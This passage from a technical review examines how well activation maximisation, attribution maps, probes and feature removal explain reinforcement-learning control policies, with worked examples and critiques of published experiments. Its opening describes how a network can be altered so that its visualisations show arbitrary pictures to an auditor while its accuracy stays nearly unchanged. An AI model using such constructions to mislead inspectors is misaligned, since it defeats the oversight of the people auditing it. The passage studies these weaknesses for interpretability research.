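where k is larger than any activation of D or F. For a natural image, E is 1, the first term vanishes and A equals F. During the search, E is 0, the second term vanishes and A equals D. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its picture shows a doughnut. Replacing every unit in the last layer in this way let the team rearrange all the pictures at will, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

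Their second method, which needs no detector, adds a term to a unit. The term is zero unless the unit responds more strongly than it does to any natural image, much like 10 · max(0, x₁ − 1) in the example above. With such terms added, activation maximisation produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units in one layer of another classifier, and the classifier's accuracy didn't change.

Both constructions assume that someone can alter the network and knows how the auditor will make the pictures. This is a concern if a manufacturer supplies the network and an outside body inspects it. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for detecting synthetic images. But it also does little to constrain how a unit responds to inputs outside the range of the training data, so a milder version of the second construction could arise by accident.

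Geirhos and colleagues looked for such a gap in an unmodified classifier by comparing how its layers responded to natural images of a class and to the synthetic picture for the same class. They measured similarity by rank correlation, scaled so that 1 meant as similar as two natural images of the same class and 0 meant as similar as images of different classes. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. So the synthetic picture of a cat activated the "cat" output largely through units that photographs of cats don't typically activate. The test covered the last-layer units of one classifier and one way of making pictures. It also doesn't show that the pictures depict the wrong objects, since two routes to an output could respond to the same object. But it removes a reason to assume that what drives the output at its maximum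 also drives it in ordinary states. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

An experimenter could run the same test on the robot arm by comparing the preferred input for "move left" with camera frames in which the arm moves left. Passing the test would not establish that the picture is trustworthy, as Geirhos and colleagues say of their own test.

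### Staying close to real observations

One remedy is to keep the search within the range of real states. If both cues are limited to values between 0 and 1, the second term of the policy a = x₂ + 10 · max(0, x₁ − 1) is always zero, and the search raises only the shortcut, x₂. The method of Zhou and colleagues, which favours high activation among natural images, would also avoid the false maximum, because real data contain no states with x₁ above 1.

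However, if x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, a method that stays close to the data will only return inputs in which they are equal. It would then produce the same pictures for the linear policies with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), which activation maximisation distinguished by leaving the training distribution. To distinguish these policies, an experimenter has to present the cues in new combinations, ideally ones that could occur in use.

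### What attribution maps can establish

Attribution starts from a real observation, but it can still run into the problem of the false maximum if it uses an unrealistic baseline. For the same misleading policy at the state (0.5, 0.5), the gradient is correctly 0 for the intended cue and 1 for the shortcut. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) also correctly gives scores of 0 and 0.5. With a baseline of (2, 0), such as an image filled with an unnaturally strong version of the intended cue, the scores become −10 and 0.5. The intended cue then receives almost all the weight because the path from the baseline to the observation crosses the region where the second term is active.

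*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that this problem is general. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the observation and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP is a popular method that averages how much an input changes the output when added to different sets of the other inputs.

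Suppose the policy's output is such a sum, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), and the baseline is a single observation x′. The two properties then force the score of the first input to be

f₁(x₁) − f₁(x′₁)

The score compares f₁ at the baseline and at the observation, so it doesn't reflect the shape of f₁ around x₁. If f₁ rises from the baseline and levels off before x₁, the score is high although small changes to x₁ have no effect. The score is zero if f₁ has returned to its baseline value at x₁, even if f₁ is steep there and small changes have a large effect.

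Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of attribution as a statistical test. A user looks at a score and decides whether the output changes when one input varies within some distance of its present value. The test's sensitivity is the probability that it detects a model whose output changes, and its specificity is the probability that it clears a model whose output doesn't, both taken for the worst model in the class. For any complete and linear method, and any way of reading its scores,

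specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than ignoring the scores and tossing a coin. The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its present value, that the baseline puts some weight outside this neighbourhood, and that the class of models includes simple functions made of linear pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the last condition.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because their slopes are the same everywhere. It also doesn't apply to the plain gradient if the question is about a sufficiently small change, which is exactly what the gradient measures, but a designer usually wants to know what happens if the ball moves or changes colour. Occlusion is exempt too because it isn't complete, but that doesn't guarantee that it works.

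The worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and used the scores to predict whether changing a feature would alter the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients did better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method tested was about as good as chance. Each feature in the image experiments was a single pixel, whereas a cue such as a ball covers many, so the experiments don't measure how well a map locates an object.

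Their alternative is to change the input many times and record the output, which works if the output can't change too abruptly. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 evaluations were enough to detect a relevant dependence more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so trying every combination of pixels isn't feasible. Varying a few properties of the scene, such as the ball's colour and position, is much more practical.

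### Naming the cue

Even if a picture correctly shows what drives the output, the viewer still has to name it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how easily a name can be applied to the wrong thing. They studied probes, small classifiers that look for a concept such as "horse" in a network's internal activations. They trained an ordinary probe, collected images without a horse that it had mistaken for horses, and used these as the positive examples for a second probe. The second probe was given no examples of horses, but it could presumably learn what tends to accompany them. Across 148 concepts, these second probes recognised the real concept with 74 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 81 per cent for ordinary probes and 50 per cent for guessing.

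An engineer might similarly find a direction in the arm's network that separates frames with the ball from frames without it, and label it "ball". Maximising the activation along that direction could produce a red patch on a table, which the engineer would see as the ball because of the label. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias, and cite advice to view images from several levels of activation, not only the most extreme. For the arm, frames that activate the direction moderately might include a red cable or a patch of bare table.

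### A correct policy that displays a distractor

A viewer may also name an ingredient correctly and misunderstand its role. Suppose a camera on a robot shakes. Let s be the true position of the target and d the shift that the shaking causes in the image. The target then appears at x₁ = s + d, while a fixed mark on the wall, whose position would otherwise be 0, appears at x₂ = d. The correct policy is

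a = x₁ − x₂ = s

which subtracts the shake and leaves the position of the target. Its preferred input of length 1 is (0.71, −0.71), so the mark on the wall is as prominent as the target, although its position in the image carries no information about where the target is. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable: it has no relation to the quantity of interest but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another input.

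The equations come from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), where x₁ and x₂ are measurements of brain activity and d is a disturbance such as the heartbeat. In another example in the paper, the uninformative measurement receives twice the weight of the informative one. Alone, the informative measurement has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct answer and the uninformative one 0.04, but their best weighted sum has a correlation of 0.92.

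Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed common attribution methods on a problem of this kind. If the noise in the two inputs has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the best linear classifier gives the suppressor, x₂, a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ times its weight on x₁. Whenever c isn't zero, gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score. In the simulations of *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), layer-wise relevance propagation also treated suppressors as important.

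Whether the scores are wrong depends on the question. Wilming and colleagues count an input as important only if it has a statistical association with the correct answer, and by that standard they are wrong. But the scores correctly show that the robot's policy relies on the mark, since moving the mark along the wall changes the action, and a designer may need to know this. They don't show that the policy treats the background as a sign of where the target is. When the camera shakes, both x₁ and x₂ shift and the action stays the same, so the policy ignores the shake, as intended. An experimenter has to test this by shaking the camera, because altering x₂ alone in the image would wrongly suggest a fault. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) makes a related point that explanations listing what would have to change for the output to change may include suppressors, and manipulating those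 has no effect on the target in the real world.

Haufe and colleagues propose a correction for linear models, which replaces each weight with the covariance between its input and the output. If s and d are independent, the covariance of x₁ with the action equals the variance of s, and that of x₂ is zero, so the correction removes the distractor. But it also hides shortcuts. If an intended cue x₁ and a shortcut x₂ always coincide, both have the same covariance with the action whether the weights are (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5), so the covariances don't show which cue the policy uses. Any method that uses correlations in the data to discard distractors has this limitation.

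### Cues that the picture leaves out

A preferred input is a single point, and a policy may produce the same action in other ways. The table compares five policies, where x₁ is again the intended cue and x₂ the shortcut. All five take the same action whenever the cues are equal.

| Policy | Preferred input of length 1 | Action with only the intended cue (1, 0) | Action with only the shortcut (0, 1) |
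|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| max(x₁, x₂) | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0 |

The policy max(x₁, x₂) acts on whichever is stronger, the intended cue x₁ or the shortcut x₂, so the shortcut alone can trigger the action. A search that starts with slightly more of the intended cue returns (1, 0), as it would for a policy that uses only that cue. Repeating the search from different starts would probably reveal the second maximum here, because there are only two, but in an image with thousands of values nobody knows how many maxima remain unfound.

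A policy that averages two cues and one that takes their minimum have the same preferred input, and both have an activation of 0.71 there. If the shortcut cue disappears, the averaging policy still acts at half strength, while the minimum policy does nothing. So when a picture shows two cues together, we can't tell from it whether the policy needs both.

The same question applies to hidden units, because a single neuron can encode several concepts at once, as Zhou and colleagues note. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether single neurons are any easier to interpret than arbitrary combinations of neurons.

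### Actions that change the next observation

Maximising a lane-keeping network's steering output shows what would produce the sharpest turn, but the network spends most of its time steering almost straight ahead. Cues that matter in ordinary driving may look minor in such a picture because each has only a small effect on any one action. Those small effects can still matter because a controller's actions, unlike a classifier's answers, affect the next image it receives.

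Small effects can accumulate. Let y be the car's distance in metres from the centre of the lane, and suppose that in each video frame the policy moves the car sideways by

a = −0.02y + 0.01b

where b is 1 if a shadow lies along the road and 0 if not. The shadow pushes the car by one centimetre per frame. The car drifts until the two terms cancel, which happens half a metre from the centre. From then on the network steers straight ahead, although the shadow determines where the car drives. If the policy corrected its position ten times as strongly, with −0.2y in place of −0.02y, the same shadow would move the car only five centimetres. Neither a preferred input nor an attribution map for one frame includes this feedback, so neither can show how much a cue matters over a whole drive.

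One could instead try to explain the reward that the policy collects. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish between explaining an action, explaining the value function's prediction, and explaining performance. In their example, a traveller reaches a junction where left and right are equally good, and turns left on seeing a road sign and right otherwise. The sign completely explains the action but contributes nothing to performance.

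The value function can make a feature the policy ignores look important, or a feature it needs look irrelevant. In a small grid where moving north is always best, Beechey and colleagues found that a location coordinate received a score of −0.5 in one state because knowing it lowered the predicted reward from 8.5 to 8, yet the policy moves north whatever the coordinate is. In a noughts-and-crosses position where the player must block the opponent, every square received a score of zero because perfect play always ends in a draw, so the prediction never changes. Yet the opponent's two marks determine the right move. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) develops the same distinction between behaviour, outcomes and predictions.

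For continuous control, Beechey and colleagues define a feature's contribution using the policy's average action when only some of the features are known. They average over states that occur under the policy, which avoids impossible observations. But if an intended cue and a shortcut always coincide, each can be inferred from the other, so the method gives each half the credit, even if the policy uses only one of them.

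*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that explanations should preserve the reward but not necessarily the exact action. A car that avoids a collision by moving left by 0.12 earns the same reward as one that moves by 0.15, so the paper treats the cause of the difference as irrelevant. A player may also move right either to catch one ball or to avoid another, and a method that only tries to reproduce the movement would highlight the same features in both cases. The paper's method learns a mask that hides parts of each frame. The fixed policy acts on the masked frame, and training adjusts the mask to keep the reward as close as possible to what the policy would earn from the full frame.

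Such a mask is not a test of whether the policy relies on a cue. It may leave out the cue that turns 0.12 into 0.15, although that cue changes what the policy does and could matter on a narrower road. To verify that the policy uses the intended cue, an experimenter therefore has to explain the action, and can use reward to judge whether an unintended influence matters. The reward has to cover enough time, because the shadow moves the car by a centimetre in a single frame, which would hardly alter the reward, and the half-metre error appears only over many frames. Yang and colleagues also extend their method to rewards over several steps.

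## Activation maximisation applied to trained control policies

Researchers have generated preferred inputs for policies that control a simulated drone, two simulated robot arms and a simulated car, and for policies that play many video games. In several of these cases they also tested how the policy behaved, so readers can check the researchers' interpretations of the images against the test results.

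In *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development*, Luo, Green and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated drone to fly into cubes scattered in front of it. The network receives a camera image and outputs the probabilities of three actions: left, forward and right. They compared three policies. The first collected almost every cube. The second had trained so briefly that it gave all three actions about the same probability whatever was in view. The third never turned left, so it collected only cubes ahead of it or to its right.

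Activation maximisation was used to search for the image that maximised the probability of each action. The first policy's images had something blocking the view on the side that matched the action. The second policy's images were noise. For the third, only the image for "right" made sense. Its image for "left" showed a weak response to something on the left, but the policy still gave "forward" a higher probability. Even the best image the search could find for "left" would therefore not have made the drone turn left, and this was apparent only from the probabilities.

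Luo and colleagues concluded that the first policy's pictures clearly explain what it is looking for, a cube on that side. But they also describe the pictures as showing that the camera's view is blocked, which is equally consistent with a policy that flies towards anything large. Only cubes blocked the view in the simulator, and Luo and colleagues tried no other object. Putting a tree on the left would have distinguished the two explanations, since a drone that looks for cubes should not fly towards it.

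The researchers also knew how each policy behaved before they interpreted its pictures, so the study shows that pictures can agree with known behaviour, which is easier than predicting unknown behaviour. The Grad-CAM attribution maps agreed less well with the policies' behaviour. For the third policy, the maps highlighted the horizon most, although this policy collected cubes on its right.

### Red pictures and a red cube

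Dai and colleagues used activation maximisation to make images from the networks controlling two robot arms, and also tested the arms with extra objects in the scene. They published a peer-reviewed version of the study in *Neurocomputing* in 2022. For the Fetch, the network moves the gripper by up to 5 centimetres along each of three axes, and the ball lies on a table. For the Jaco, it sets the speeds of six joints, and the ball can be anywhere in a cube 40 centimetres wide.

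Each robot was trained with and without proprioception, and with and without domain randomisation. With domain randomisation, the simulator changed the colours and textures of the robot, table, floor and background at every time step but kept the ball red. Because the table or a robot part could also turn red, going to anything red no longer guaranteed the reward.

For Fetch arms trained without randomisation, many second-layer filters responded most strongly to red, and red dominated the pictures that maximised the policy's outputs. With randomisation, second-layer filters tended to respond most strongly to a red patch surrounded by blue-green, which Dai and colleagues compare to the ball. The output pictures also contained a wider range of colours. Apart from colour, Dai and colleagues found the output pictures largely uninterpretable.

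In one case they did offer an interpretation, but it doesn't match the robot. They report that activation maximisation produced strong visual patterns only for the first and third outputs of a Fetch arm, and explain that these outputs drive the rotating base and the elbow, the most important joints for reaching. However, they also say that the Fetch's three outputs move the gripper along three axes, and that only the Jaco's outputs drive joints. Either they named the wrong robot, or they gave a plausible explanation for patterns that show something else.

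The table gives the percentage of trials in which the arms reached the ball. The first four columns of results are averages over five networks trained from different random seeds. The last column is for the best network only, averaged over nine positions of the cube.

| Arm | Ball only | Blue ball added | Yellow ball added | Red cube added | Red cube, nine positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, camera only | 100 | 100 | 99.3 | 77.5 | 44 |
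| Fetch, with proprioception | 100 | 99.5 | 87.5 | 24.3 | 35 |
| Fetch, randomised, camera only | 98.3 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 91.3 | 50 |
| Fetch, randomised, with proprioception | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 | 49 |
| Jaco, camera only | 99.5 | 72.0 | 28.1 | 27.4 | 18 |
| Jaco, with proprioception | 99.5 | 91.4 | 45.1 | 25.8 | 20 |
| Jaco, randomised, camera only | 65.0 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 63.6 | 41 |
| Jaco, randomised, with proprioception | 99.1 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 97.0 | 46 |

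The red in the pictures agrees with the Fetch results. A blue ball hardly affects the arms. A yellow ball, which has a red component, does some harm to one of them, and a red cube does a lot. One could have correctly predicted from the pictures that the Fetch arms trained without randomisation would be vulnerable to red objects.

The pictures are less useful for judging how vulnerable each arm is. Both of these arms have red pictures, but the red cube cuts success to 77.5 per cent for one and 24.3 per cent for the other. Dai and colleagues suggest that the camera-only arm develops better vision because it has to find its own gripper in the image, and that this helps it distinguish shapes to some extent. The comparison isn't exact, because they made the pictures from the best network of each kind but averaged these scores over all five. In the last column, which also uses the best network,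 the gap is smaller, at 44 against 35.

Redness doesn't fully explain the Jaco's behaviour either, because a blue ball lowered the camera-only arm's success rate from 99.5 to 72 per cent.

Scores in the last column are lower than in the red-cube column before it for every arm but one, and the score for the randomised Fetch with proprioception falls from 96.3 to 49. Dai and colleagues give no reason. The choice of network is unlikely to explain the drop, because choosing the best network should raise the score and the five networks were within about 2 points of each other in the earlier test. The most likely explanation is the position of the cube, which in the earlier test may have been somewhere that rarely drew the arm away from the ball.

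Dai and colleagues conclude that position has little effect, because the scores for the nine positions vary little. This shows only that those nine positions produce similar scores. The paper reports a standard deviation of 10 points for this arm, so none of the nine scores can be more than about 28 points above their average, or higher than 77. Either the earlier position was not among the nine, or another setting also changed.

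This changes what can be concluded from the test about domain randomisation. The randomised Fetch arms had seemed almost unaffected by the red cube, but in the later test they failed about half the time. Even their successes may not show that they favoured the ball. An arm succeeds if its gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the ball's centre, and on the Fetch's table the ball lies within an area of 21 by 31 centimetres. If the cube stood in the middle of that area, an arm that always went to the cube would still succeed for about 48 per cent of ball positions (a circle of radius 10 centimetres covers 314 of the 651 square centimetres). Counting how often the gripper went to the cube would have shown whether the arms favoured the ball.

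The team's occlusion maps don't predict the results well either. Among the randomised Fetch arms, the map highlighted the cube for the one with proprioception but not for the camera-only one, yet the cube reduced success by about 3 points for the first and 7 for the second. Among the Jaco arms without randomisation, the map highlighted the cube strongly for the camera-only arm and hardly at all for the other, yet both lost more than 70 points. For the randomised camera-only Jaco, the map at first seemed not to highlight the robot. Dai and colleagues knew that the policy had to see the arm to succeed, and on closer inspection they found a faint trace around it that someone without that knowledge could easily have missed.

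### Pictures that nobody can read

The Fetch pictures at least had a recognisable colour, but on video games the method has often produced less recognisable images. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried it on a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates how much reward will follow each action, called the action's Q-value. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. They applied the usual regularisers, including blurring and random shifts, rotations and crops, but the searches still ended in fooling examples, images that strongly activate the output but look nothing like the game.

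Such and colleagues also could not interpret the pictures they got by maximising or minimising the outputs of a DQN trained on Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine. For Rainbow, a more elaborate algorithm based on DQN, the picture seemed to show the seabed and the submarine's location. The difference may arise because the Rainbow output was a probability of low reward, while the DQN output was a Q-value.

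Such and colleagues also got mixed results from their pictures of hidden units. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, one of three Rainbow units appeared to respond to lanes. In Pong, units responded most strongly to vertical lines and small objects that looked like balls, but the researchers caution that these suggestive images need further investigation. They adjusted some of the regularisers by hand to improve the pictures, which makes it harder to treat a recognisable result as independent evidence.

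Real observations helped to interpret some units. One synthetic input for Seaquest contained objects that blink from one frame to the next. The image patches that most activated the same unit showed the submarine blinking as it was about to run out of oxygen, so the two methods agreed. For another unit, the synthetic input was unclear, but the patches showed the submarine near the surface. These checks concern what a unit responds to, and Such and colleagues didn't alter the game or the unit to see whether the agent's play changed.

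Activation maximisation failed almost completely on a CoinRun agent. Researchers trained the agent on randomly generated levels until it failed only about one level in 200. The agent sees one 64 by 64 pixel image at a time and has no memory. Beyond the first layer, activation maximisation gave featureless clouds of colour. The researchers changed the amount of jitter, penalised extreme colours and maximised combinations of units. They also retrained the agent with randomly generated artwork and with noise added to the images. None of this noticeably improved the pictures.

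Rupprecht and colleagues think the features that game-playing networks learn are too simple to reconstruct a frame from. The CoinRun researchers suggest their network recognises objects by small configurations of pixels, a method that works in the game but gives unpredictable results on the other images the search can reach. If so, the cloud-like images may accurately show what maximises a unit's activation but nothing about what activates it during play.

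The CoinRun researchers also proposed the diversity hypothesis, which is that a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if and only if its training is varied enough at that level. To test it, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 game levels, with two agents for each number of levels. Two of the researchers judged whether eight features of each agent were interpretable, using real image patches and attribution. They judged about 20 per cent interpretable for agents trained on 100 levels and 84 per cent for those trained on 100,000. Over the same range, the share of unfamiliar levels that the agents completed rose from about 63 to 99 per cent.

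The judgements were noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge rated 52.5 per cent of the features as interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. The judges could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. The researchers call the hypothesis highly unproven.

If it holds, domain randomisation should make a controller's features easier to interpret. It did give the filters in the robot-arm controllers more structure, but the images for the policy's outputs did not become clearer, and the randomised artwork in CoinRun didn't help activation maximisation. Even a clear feature would not show how the agent uses it. A CoinRun network may detect coins reliably and still run past a coin that has been moved, as the agents of Langosco and colleagues did.

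### Searching among generated scenes

Rupprecht and colleagues responded to the fooling images by restricting the search to scenes that a generator can produce. They let the agent play, with one action in ten chosen at random, and recorded 10,000 frames. They then trained a generator of a type called a variational autoencoder. It has an encoder, which compresses a frame s into a distribution over 100 numbers, and a decoder, which turns 100 such numbers back into a frame. Training minimises

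L(s) = L_p(s) + ηL_a(s) + λKL(f(s), N(0, I))

where f(s) is the distribution that the encoder produces, and η and λ are small constants that set the weight of the last two terms.

The first term, L_p, measures how much the rebuilt frame differs from the original. An ordinary autoencoder tends to lose small objects, such as the ball in Pong, because they occupy few pixels. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore weight each pixel by an attribution map of the agent, so that errors count most in the pixels the agent is most sensitive to. The second term, L_a, penalises differences between the agent's outputs for the original and rebuilt frames. The third, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, keeps the compressed frames close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so a search that starts from random numbers can still produce a plausible frame.

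To test the generator, Rupprecht and colleagues had the agent play from frames the generator had reconstructed. In Pong the agent's average score stayed at 14, but it dropped to −8 when an ordinary autoencoder reconstructed the frames. In Q*bert the score fell from 64 to 31 with the generator. The Q*bert generator must therefore lose or distort some of the information the agent uses, and searching through the generator cannot recover what it lost.

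The search then changes the 100 numbers instead of the pixels, to reach a target that the experimenter chooses. One target is a high Q-value for a single action. Another, called T⁻, looks for scenes in which even the best action has a low Q-value. It replaces the maximum with a smooth version:

T⁻(q) = Σ_i q_i exp(βq_i) / Σ_k exp(βq_k)

For Q-values of 1 and 3 and β = 2, for example, this gives 2.96, close to the maximum of 3. The search minimises this value. The opposite target, T⁺, raises the lowest Q-value, and T^± widens the gap between the best and worst actions to find scenes in which the choice matters. Other targets raise or lower the sum of the Q-values.

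In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface when its oxygen runs low, so going up is then the only sensible action. Rupprecht and colleagues searched for scenes that gave each action a high Q-value, and many of the scenes they found showed low oxygen, regardless of the action. They inferred that the agent had not learned the importance of surfacing. They then watched it play, and it mostly died of suffocation.

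Watching the agent play confirms the flaw, but the generated images are weaker evidence than they seem. The generator learned from frames of an agent that often suffocated, so low oxygen may have been common in those frames. If so, it would appear in many generated scenes whatever the target. A random sample from the generator would show how often it appears. Raising the Q-value of "left" also doesn't ensure that it exceeds the Q-value of "up", so the agent might still have surfaced in some of these scenes. Such and colleagues found a similar failure by watching videos of other Seaquest agents. Agents trained by three different methods dived to the bottom and shot fish until their oxygen ran out. Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledge that someone could find the flaw in the 10,000 recorded frames, but point out that reviewing a handful of generated ones is much quicker.

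Rupprecht and colleagues also trained agents to drive in a simulator they had built. The first was rewarded for speed and for avoiding swerves and pedestrians. Scenes in which it favoured braking mostly contained cars and people, but one showed an empty road, which they took as a sign that it braked unnecessarily. A second agent trained among careful pedestrians, who crossed at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They used the T⁻ target to look for scenes from which this agent expected little reward. The scenes contained cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit anyone. They concluded that the agent did not recognise the danger to pedestrians. When they put it among distracted pedestrians who stepped into the road while looking at their phones, it ran people over.

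The missing pedestrians may reflect the generator more than the agent. If the generator was trained on frames of the agent's own driving, as in the games, those frames contained few people in front of a moving car. It would then rarely produce such a scene, even for an agent that expected a heavy penalty for hitting someone. Rupprecht and colleagues show that their method can create new scenes, as 73 per cent of samples differed from the nearest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels. But different buildings or cars could account for that, so the measure doesn't show that the generator could have put a person in front of the car.

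Training another generator on frames with distracted pedestrians would help to show whether the generator or the agent explains the lack of endangered people in the pictures. If the search still found none, that would suggest the agent is responsible. One could also use the original generator with an agent known to brake for people. If the pictures again lacked endangered pedestrians, their absence would not be evidence about either agent. The collisions are strong evidence of a failure, but they came from changing the pedestrians' behaviour, and anyone who knew how the agent had been trained could have proposed that test without a picture.

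Rupprecht and colleagues also describe their finding more modestly, as the discovery of a bias in the training data. The pictures support this claim better, because a gap in the data would affect both the agent and the generator. In the abstract of their paper, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020, they still recommend the approach as a potentially important tool for AI safety.

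### Removing part of the network

Researchers can also test a picture of a hidden unit by switching the unit off. Dai and colleagues did this for every filter in the two convolutional layers of their arms' policies. In one randomised Jaco arm with proprioception, several first-layer filters looked dead because their pictures showed no pattern. One of these pictures was almost black, yet removing its filter cut the success rate from 81 to 72 per cent. Dai and colleagues conclude that one can't properly judge a filter's importance by activation maximisation.

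The 81 per cent figure is puzzling, since arms of this kind reached the ball in 99.1 per cent of ordinary trials. The paper doesn't say which test produced it. The team ran the removals both with ordinary images and with added noise, so the figure may come from the noisy tests. It is also close to the success rate of the best randomised Jaco arm without proprioception, which was about 80 per cent. Either way, it is reasonable to conclude that a black picture may belong to a working filter, because a filter that responds to darkness has a black preferred input when pixel values can't go below zero.

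By contrast, removing any single filter hardly affected the Fetch arms, including those whose second-layer filters had responded most strongly to red. The activation-maximisation image may correctly show what a filter responds to, but the arm can work without that filter.

The CoinRun researchers carried out the most informative test of this kind, though they had to find the features without activation maximisation. They took a layer with 32 channels and used integrated gradients to estimate how much each channel, at each position in the image, contributed to the value function. They collected these scores from a few thousand frames in a matrix V, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel, and approximated it as

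V ≈ WH

where W and H contain no negative numbers. This is called non-negative matrix factorisation. Each row of H describes a combination of channels that tend to contribute together, and the corresponding column of W records where it does so. Since attribution scores can be negative, the researchers first separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them. They named each combination by looking at the real image patches that activated it most. One seemed to respond to buzzsaws, which the agent has to avoid, and another to enemies moving left.

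A feature's name can be incomplete. One feature that responded strongly to coins also responded to a white square in the top left corner of the image, where the game displays the agent's speed. The features also produced errors. For a single frame, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked enough like a coin to raise the estimated chance of success from 95 to 98 per cent, though this didn't affect what the agent did.

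To test the names, the researchers edited the network so that later layers could no longer receive a given feature. If v is the feature's direction among the 32 channels, multiplying the activations by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes whatever lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. They ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it collided with. The table gives the percentage of levels lost to each cause.

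| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

The results test whether each feature is named correctly, as well as how important it is. If the "buzzsaw" feature had represented obstacles in general, removing it should also have caused more collisions with enemies. Removing the other feature did increase collisions with enemies moving right, from 0.12 to 0.97 per cent, but enemies can change direction, so some may have been moving left when the agent should have reacted.

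The agent uses the buzzsaw feature, but it also has other ways to detect buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent lost 32.2 per cent of levels to them. Removing the feature raised losses only about two fifths as much as making the buzzsaws invisible did. Repeating the edit increased this to at most about 50 per cent before the agent's other abilities suffered. Studying only this feature would have missed much of how the agent avoids buzzsaws.

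A similar intervention worked on an agent trained to find cheese in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) combined the network's activations for different inputs into a "cheese vector". On average over 100 mazes, subtracting this vector as the agent chose a move made it substantially less likely to move towards the cheese. As in CoinRun, the evidence came from changing the network and did not require a synthesised picture.

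### Evidence for real-valued actions

Most of these policies choose from a short list of actions, even where the task involves continuous movement.

| Policy | Form of the action | What the search maximised |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | One of three actions | Probability of an action |
| Fetch arm | One of five settings for each of three axes | Largest positive setting, value estimate, filters |
| Jaco arm | One of five settings for each of six joints | Largest positive setting, value estimate, filters |
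| Atari agents | One of the game's joystick actions | Action outputs, combinations of them, hidden units |
| CoinRun agent | One of nine actions | Hidden units |
| Simulated car | Not specified | Braking, low expected reward |

Rupprecht and colleagues describe driving as continuous control but do not specify the form of their agent's outputs. They mention a braking action, which suggests that braking was a separate choice.

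Published studies that apply activation maximisation to a reinforcement-learning policy with real-valued outputs and then test the interpretation are hard to find. Dai and colleagues' work on robot arms comes closest, but the arms' five settings make the task easier to study. An experimenter could compare the preferred inputs for a small and a large movement in the same direction, to see whether the target is further from the gripper for the large one. Maximising a single real-valued output would show only the preferred input for the largest movement. Dai and colleagues didn't make this comparison, so their study leaves open whether preferred inputs can show how a policy sets the size of a movement.

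Direct replications of these experiments are also hard to find, and recent work on related questions has mostly used other methods. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and images rebuilt by an autoencoder to compare five CoinRun agents, each trained on only ten levels. In the earlier CoinRun experiments, features were hard to interpret even after training on 100 levels, so these agents are a poor test of whether more varied training makes features easier to interpret.

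*ReShap* (2026) compresses Atari game frames into 16 features, scores each feature's contribution to the policy's choice of action, and fits a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the policy. Someone still has to work out what each feature represents in the game before they can name the cue the policy uses.

Work on robots has moved towards controlling hidden units. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies policies that take camera images and written instructions. A second policy learns to set the activations of selected neurons while the robot moves, and is rewarded both for completing the task and for properties such as height or speed. Setting the activations makes it possible to measure an effect on physical movement, which a preferred input alone can't do. But a neuron that changes the robot's speed when its activation is set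 artificially may have little influence in ordinary operation, so its natural range of activity matters as much here as it does for a synthesised image.

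## Experiments that change the scene or the network

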